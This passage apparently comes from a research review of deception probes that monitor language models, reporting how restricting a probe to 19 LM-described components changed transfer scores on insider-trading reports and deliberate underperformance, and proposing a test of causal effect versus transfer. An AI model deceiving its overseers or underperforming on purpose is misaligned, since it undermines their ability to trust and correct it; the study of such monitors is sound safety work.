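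A monitor for unknown situations can't rely on labels from them, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. A language model examined the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how well it would apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The method may have worked because it removed details specific to the role-playing scenarios. The 19 components might also be the ones that affect the model's answers, but Yoo and Skapars did not test this by removing any of them from the running model.

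Neither their study nor Natarajan and colleagues' study compares transfer with causal effect, so the argument for a causal link remains plausible but untested on these datasets. A researcher could test it by training many deception probes on one dataset, measuring how much each probe's direction affects the model's answers there, and checking whether the directions with larger effects also detect deception better on the other datasets. The comparison would have to hold accuracy on the first dataset constant, since more accurate probes might have larger effects and transfer better for that reason alone.
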